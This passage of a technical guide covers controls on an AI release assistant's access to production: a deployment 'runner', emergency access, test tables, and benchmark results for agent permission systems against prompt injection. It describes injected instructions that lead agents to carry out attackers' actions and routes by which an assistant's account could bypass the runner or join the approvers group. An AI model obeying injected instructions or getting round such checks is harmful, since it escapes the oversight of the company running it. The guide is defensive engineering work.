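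This requirement at AWS is separate from a later story about Amazon's retail site. In March 2026, after outages on the site, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

### Emergency access

Emergency access lets a person change production without the runner. It has to work when the runner, the approval service and the normal login system are all down, so it needs its own accounts and network connection, as the separate rollback path does. The rollback path will cover many emergencies, but it can only return a service to an earlier build.

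The company could handle emergency access like this:

1. It gives access to a few experienced engineers, perhaps four, so that one of them can always be reached. Each has a separate account and a hardware key, and uses a machine on which no agent runs.
2. The engineer records the reason in a sentence and receives a credential that lasts an hour. If a colleague is awake, they join the session and watch.
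3. The system immediately alerts the other engineers and the security team, through a channel that the person using the access can't switch off.
4. It copies a record of the session to a machine that this person can't write to.
5. When the emergency is over, the company cancels the credential, and the runner checks what is now running on each server.
6. Within two working days, somebody who wasn't involved reviews what the engineer did and whether a job could have done it.

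The fifth step is easy to forget. The runner relies on its deployment history for rollbacks, and an emergency change isn't in that history. If an engineer puts b22 of payments on production by hand and the runner's history still shows b24 there, the next rollback may use the wrong build. The runner should reject further payments jobs until its records match the servers.

Drills test both the access and the alerts. Every three months, each of the four engineers could make a small change to staging with the login service switched off and no warning. An expired key or an alert that goes to someone who has left is much less trouble to find in a drill than during an outage.

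Emergency access lets one person act without a second key, and the alerts and the review only partly make up for that lost protection. Neither a release deadline nor an approver's refusal is a good enough reason to use it.

### When an exception should become a job

Frequent exceptions usually mean that the interface lacks a job. Each month, the company can review the requests the runner refused, the changes engineers made by hand, and the uses of emergency access. If the same need appears three times, somebody should consider adding a job for it. Two emergencies with the same cause deserve attention sooner, because people worked around the normal checks both times.

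The company can also learn from the approvals. If engineers have approved 200 restarts of search without refusing any, and none caused trouble, the company could probably stop requiring approval for them and rely on the batch limits. If engineers refuse a third of the requests for a job, its arguments may be too broad, or the assistant may be working from bad information.

A count of refused requests can be misleading when the requests come from an agent. An outsider who can write error reports could get the assistant to request a "migrate" job every day until the job seemed urgently needed. The engineers should find out what problem is behind the requests before they add a job to the list.

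### Adding a job and removing it

Suppose the record shows that engineers cleared the search cache by hand 14 times in October, each time because customers were seeing old prices after a catalogue update. The search team could propose this job:

```yaml
job: clear-search-cache
need: customers see old prices after catalogue updates (14 times in October)
owner: search team
arguments:
  environment:
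    one_of: [staging, production]
limits:
  per_day: 4
tests:
  - refuses any other environment
  - refuses a fifth request on the same day
  - search stays up while the cache refills
remove_after: 2027-04-30
```

A reviewer can use the written need to judge whether the job is broader than necessary. This job raises the number of possible requests from 56 to 58. A general job for clearing any service's cache would raise it to 64, and nobody has asked for the other six. The owner answers questions about the job and fixes it when the service changes. For the third test, the team should clear the cache on staging under a realistic load, because an empty cache sends every search to the database, which might be overloaded on a busy afternoon.

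Other engineers then review the proposal. Similarly, AWS says that the configuration files that determine which tools an agent can reach should be reviewed in the same way as access policies. The reviewers should look at any new permission the runner needs, as well as the few lines that define the job. The job can run on staging for a week or two before the company allows it on production.

A month before the job's removal date, the runner sends a reminder to the search team, who can renew the job if it is still needed. If nobody answers, the runner starts refusing the job on 1 May. An engineer then deletes the job's code, removes any permission that only this job used, and sends a test request to confirm that the runner refuses it. The old permission needs a separate test to confirm that it no longer works, because Cline's staff thought they had cancelled a publishing token that still worked.

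Lack of use doesn't always justify removing a job. The company may go half a year without rolling back the accounts service, but it will still need that job if a bad build locks everyone out. The owners of such jobs should renew them based on regular tests on staging.

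## Test the interface and judge it

An engineer can test most of the runner without affecting production by connecting a copy of it to a fake deployment program that only records the instructions it receives. A test should check both the runner's response and the fake program's record, because a faulty runner could return "refused" after starting the job.

### A table of expected answers

The assistant can make 56 different requests. Trying each one as the assistant, as an on-call engineer and as an identity the runner doesn't know gives 168 cells, which a program can check in full. Suppose the company lets an on-call engineer roll back or restart a production service at once, but wants a colleague's approval for a new build:

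| Job and environment | Requests | Release assistant | On-call engineer | Unknown identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deploy, staging | 20 | Run | Run | Refuse |
| rollback, staging | 4 | Run | Run | Refuse |
| restart, staging | 4 | Run | Run | Refuse |
| deploy, production | 20 | Wait for approval | Wait for a colleague's approval | Refuse |
| rollback, production | 4 | Wait for approval | Run | Refuse |
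| restart, production | 4 | Wait for approval | Run | Refuse |

The runner should run 64 of the 168, hold 48 and refuse 56. Whoever writes the expected answers should work from the reviewed policy, not the runner's code, and should preferably not have written that code. Otherwise the same misunderstanding could end up in both the code and the expected answers.

The cells marked "run" need checking as much as the refusals. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a customer-service policy that listed an operation for deleting customers but made it impossible to use, because one rule required something another excluded. If the rollback job had a fault like this, the company might not notice until it needed a rollback.

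The same 168 cells should go through all seven routes into the runner, which makes 1,176 cases and takes about 20 minutes at one second each. *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies*, a list of faults that the security company Doyensec has found in such runners, recommends looking for differences between a service's command-line and programming interfaces, and sending two requests at the same moment. Two simultaneous restarts of search should still take down only one batch of servers.

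Tests can have faults too. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) put deliberate errors into their own policy software to see whether its tests would catch them. The tests caught all 23 errors that changed the software's behaviour. The company could check its own tests the same way, for example by deleting the line that compares a build with its service and confirming that a test fails.

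### Malformed and missing values

The table covers only well-formed requests. The engineer should also test each argument by leaving it out, sending it twice, sending a list instead of one value, changing the case of a letter, and adding a space or a line break. Another request should include a field the job doesn't declare. The runner should refuse all of these requests.

Some of the best invalid requests to test are made only of valid parts. A runner that only checks whether the digest is on the approved list will refuse every malformed digest but still put a search build on the payments servers. The company has 20 approved builds, five for each of its four services, so there are 60 ways to pair a service with another service's build, or 120 across the two environments, and a program can try them all.

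Engineers can also generate invalid requests at random. Suppose the runner correctly refuses 300 of them. If its true failure rate is p, and the requests are independent, the chance of 300 correct refusals in a row is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

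The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

This applies only to requests drawn the same way, and an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. The CodeBuild filters accepted any account number that contained a trusted one. If the trusted number had seven digits and a tester drew nine-digit numbers at random, each draw would have about three chances in ten million of exposing the fault, and 300 draws about one chance in 11,000. Someone who read the pattern and knew about anchors would have found it in a minute. Random tests are good at finding crashes and mishandled odd values, but testers still need to read the rules to find faults like this one.

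### Switch off each dependency

The runner depends on at least six things: the job list, the approved builds, the inventory, the deployment history, the approval service and the log. Each can fail to respond, respond too late or return an empty result, which makes 18 faults. Running all 56 of the assistant's requests under each fault adds 1,008 cases. The company has already decided what the runner should do in these conditions, so the engineer only has to compare the runner's behavior with those decisions. The runner should refuse most of the requests. The main exceptions are production rollbacks and restarts while the approval service is down, which the engineer should test with all the company's conditions met and then with each one broken in turn.

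Engineers can easily forget to test what happens when the log is unavailable. A runner that can't record a job should refuse it, unless it can keep the record locally and send it on later. Engineers also tend to stop testing once the runner refuses a job, before they check how it recovers. When the failed dependency comes back, the runner should check every waiting request again, because some will have expired and an engineer may have dealt with others by hand.

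A dependency can also be running but return wrong information. Doyensec gives the example of a rule that limits the share of machines that can reboot at once. An attacker who could make dead machines look alive would defeat the rule without changing it. To test for this, the engineer can break a staging server, have it keep reporting that it is healthy, and see whether a gradual restart stops. It will stop only if the health check sends the server a real request and checks the reply.

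### Try to reach production without the runner

For this test, the engineer logs in to the release assistant's machine under the assistant's account and tries to deploy with each credential the account can read. A spare server with production's access rules and no customers is a safe target. The engineer should also try to deploy through the cloud provider's own interface, the deployment bot in the chat and any other service the assistant can contact. Each attempt should fail, and attempts on the server should alert somebody.

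If the firewall stops the connection, the engineer hasn't learned whether the server would have accepted the credential. The engineer should therefore repeat the test from a machine that the firewall allows through, and then from the runner's own machine under a different account. If the last attempt succeeds, the servers are probably checking the network address and not the runner's identity.

The engineer should also try to change permissions while acting as the assistant. Doyensec warns that if people can edit group membership through the production service itself, an attacker can too, and so bypass all its other controls. At the company, an attacker could add the assistant's account to the group of approvers.

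These results go out of date quickly. A new token in a forgotten file can invalidate them the next day, so the company should automate as many of the attempts as it can and run them nightly.

### Compare the exposed jobs with the reviewed list

Engineers change the runner's code far more often than its job list, and a change to the code can expose a new job by accident. Agora's developers check for this every time they build the software, which is designed to keep AI agents from creating new capabilities. Quarry Systems' *The privilege boundary* lists nine tools that an agent may call. Three start, describe or cancel a piece of work, three list what is available, and three submit a larger plan and follow its progress. An automated check fetches the names of the server's tools and fails the build unless they are exactly those nine. It also fails the build if any name matches the pattern for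 registering or assigning capabilities, regardless of the list. Quarry Systems argues that without such a check the boundary would be only a policy, and policies decay as code changes.

Agora's check compares names, so one of the nine tools could gain a dangerous argument and still pass. The company should compare the whole definition of each job:

```python
def test_exposed_jobs():
    exposed = runner.describe_jobs()
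    reviewed = load_json("/reviewed/jobs.json")
    assert exposed == reviewed
```

`describe_jobs` returns every job with its arguments, permitted values and limits, as the finished program will apply them. The reviewed file belongs in the separate repository that holds the company's other rules. The comparison also fails if a job disappears, which is useful for jobs like rollback that people rarely request. It can't detect a restart job that has started installing new builds, so the company still needs the tests with the fake deployment program.

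### Measured results for restricted AI agents

All these tests check whether the runner follows its rules. Researchers have also measured how well rules of this kind stop a deceived agent, and how much useful work they prevent. Many use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, in which an attacker's instructions appear in material the agent reads. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's action. Researchers also run the tasks without an attack to see how many the agent can still complete under the rules.

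Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each call an agent makes against rules about the tool's name and arguments. CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a separate model handles untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. The figures for both in the table below come from developers of rival systems, who ran them for comparison and had less reason than the original developers to tune them well.

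In AgentCap, the developer writes a policy in advance for each kind of work. For each call that passes the policy, the system issues a signed token that names one action and one resource, expires soon and allows a limited number of uses. Arguments that the policy marks as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, must also come from a trusted source.

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) instead have a model derive permissions from each user's request before the model sees any untrusted material. Ordinary code checks every call against these permissions. If the agent needs something they don't cover, a separate model decides whether to grant it.

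Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda put a proxy between the agent and the systems it uses. The data owner limits what any agent may do, and a second policy for each agent can only tighten those limits. The proxy also removes protected records and fields from replies before they reach the agent.

| System | Where the permissions come from | Test | Attack success without and with the policy | Fall in tasks completed | Who ran the test |
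|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each task | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% without; with it, higher than AgentCap's 5.1% | 13.4 points | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao |
| CaMeL | A program written for each task | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% and 0% | 23.2 points | Li and colleagues |
| AgentCap | A fixed policy for each kind of work | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 3.1 points | Its designers |
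| AgentCap | The same | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 7.2 points | Its designers |
| ToolFence | A model, for each task, with later additions | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% and 0% | 2.0 points | Its designers |
| Out-of-band proxy | A fixed policy in two levels | 71 tasks on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, four models | 57.6% and 0.2%, counting any exposure of protected data | 18.2 points | Its designers |

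The last row isn't comparable with the others. Its failures include cases where protected data reached the agent with no attacker involved, and its drop in completed tasks is measured over all tasks, including 12 that the policy was supposed to refuse or hold. Both groups used AgentDojo, but with different models and attack texts, which is partly why their agents started from different rates.

With no instructions about data, agents completed a forbidden change in 8.1% of trials. Adding six written rules to the prompt reduced this to 5.5%, and adding the proxy to those rules reduced it to zero. This is the proxy result most relevant to a deployment runner. Millstone and colleagues also tried using a second model to review the agent's answers, but this review happened after the changes had been made.

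The zero attack success rates need the same caution as 300 correct refusals. AgentCap's zero came from 949 attacked runs, which would put the success rate below about 0.3% if the runs were independent, but they aren't, because they combine a much smaller number of tasks and attacks. Attackers who adapt do better. In tests where an attacker had refined the instructions beforehand and spread them through a long task, ToolFence reduced attack success on Qwen3-max only from 76.3% to 29.4%, although no defence in the comparison did better. When the attacker was a model that kept changing its approach over up to 15 turns, attacks succeeded in 2 of 227 runs with the proxy and 173 of 231 without it, but that attacker knew nothing about the policy.

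The measurements of AgentCap, ToolFence and the proxy cited here all come from the people who designed them, though Redpanda also runs a version of the proxy in production. The tests are fairly good evidence that checks outside the model stop most attacks that the model alone would let through. None of them involved a deployment runner, so the company would have to measure how many attacks would succeed against the release assistant.

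### Fixed lists and permissions for each task

The five systems differ most in whether somebody writes the permissions in advance or a model works them out for each task. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 79 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with no policy, 76 with AgentCap's fixed policies, and 66 with Progent's generated ones. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that the generated policies often permitted only the values that the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. But the researchers had the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the fixed policies, an advantage that a company whose agents do unpredictable work wouldn't have.

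Li and colleagues show what can happen when permissions can't grow during a task. On another benchmark, with attacks present, ToolFence completed 44.3% of tasks. When they removed its ability to grant more permissions, it completed 35.8%, fewer than the 40.1% the agent completed with no defence. Attack success hardly changed, at 5.1% with the extra grants and 4.8% without. But granting permissions during a task means a model decides what the agent may do, and Li and colleagues found that an attack spread over several records could lead the model to approve permissions that were too broad.

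They also tested how narrow a permission has to be. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a permission that named only the tool let through 89% of unauthorized calls. Requiring the arguments to come from the right source reduced this to 85%, requiring the right stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 6%. The researchers added many wrong-stage and over-limit calls to test those last two checks, so the large drops partly reflect their choice of cases. The 89% is still a good reason not to judge an allowlist by its tool names.

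A release assistant does the same few things every week, so a fixed list suits it. The company could still narrow the list for each task. If an engineer asks the assistant to deal with a fault in search, the runner could accept only the 14 requests that concern search until the task ends. A model could choose the service from the engineer's request, provided that its choice can only remove requests from the reviewed list, so that a wrong choice would at worst lead to a refusal.

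### False denials, burden, delay and records

A runner that refused everything would pass every security test. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, therefore recommends reporting false denials, delay, the burden of approvals and the effort of writing policies alongside the attacks prevented. It also recommends judging a defence both by how often an agent obeys an attacker and by the most serious thing the agent could then do. For the release assistant, the requests that matter most by that second measure are again the 28 production requests.

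To measure false denials, the company can replay last month's legitimate changes against the copy of the runner. If 150 of them fit one of the three jobs and the runner refuses six, the rate is 4%, and someone should investigate each refusal. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use a stricter measure for agents, the share of tasks that fail because the agent never got access to a tool it legitimately needed. This counts work that didn't get done, whereas a single refusal may only lead to a retry. Both measures require a large sample of ordinary work. Only five of the 71 tasks in the proxy's tests should have passed unchanged, which Millstone and colleagues say is too few to establish a general rate of false denials.

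The company should record how many approval requests each engineer handles in a day, how long each takes, and whether approvers refuse the bad requests it occasionally plants as a test. Writing and updating policies is also a burden, though on different people.

The checks themselves add little delay. Each AgentCap check took less than a fifth of a millisecond. Systems that call a model are slower. On the same set of tasks, an agent took 6.3 seconds with no defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. Even the longest of these delays hardly matters for a 90-minute deployment, but waiting for a person can matter. The company should measure the time from request to start separately for nights and weekends, because a good overall average could hide a two-hour wait on a Sunday.

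Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in every environment. They want each record to include the task's purpose, the authority behind it, its inputs and outputs, and the policy's decision. A simple test is to pick ten production changes at random and ask somebody who wasn't involved to find the request, approver, build and rules in force for each. The tester should also put a fake password in a job's output and then search the logs for it, since a log that keeps everything can leak secrets.

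### A checklist for reviewers

| Item | Evidence that would satisfy a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Job list | All 168 answers match a table written from the policy, on every route, and the fake deployment program's record agrees |
| Arguments | The runner refused every malformed value and all 120 pairings of a service with another service's build |
| Quality of the tests | Engineers broke the runner on purpose in several places, and a test failed each time |
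| Failures | Results for each dependency when it was off, late or returned nothing, including the permitted rollbacks and restarts |
| Other ways to production | Dated results of direct attempts from the assistant's account, with every credential it can read, and with each barrier tested separately |
| Exposed jobs | A build that failed because somebody added an unreviewed job as a test, and another that failed because of a new argument |
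| Approvals | The runner refused an approval that had expired, one already used, one for a different build, and one given by the requester |
| Batch limits | A deliberately bad restart on staging stopped after the first batch, even with two requests at once |
| Separate rollback path | A real rollback on staging within the last month, with the runner switched off |
| Emergency access | The record of the last drill, showing who received the alerts and how soon |
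| False denials | A replay of at least a month of legitimate changes, with a reason for every refusal |
| Burden and delay | Approvals per engineer per day, the share of planted requests that approvers refused, and waiting times for nights and weekends |
| Records | Somebody who wasn't involved traced ten random production changes to a request, an approver, a build and a version of the rules |
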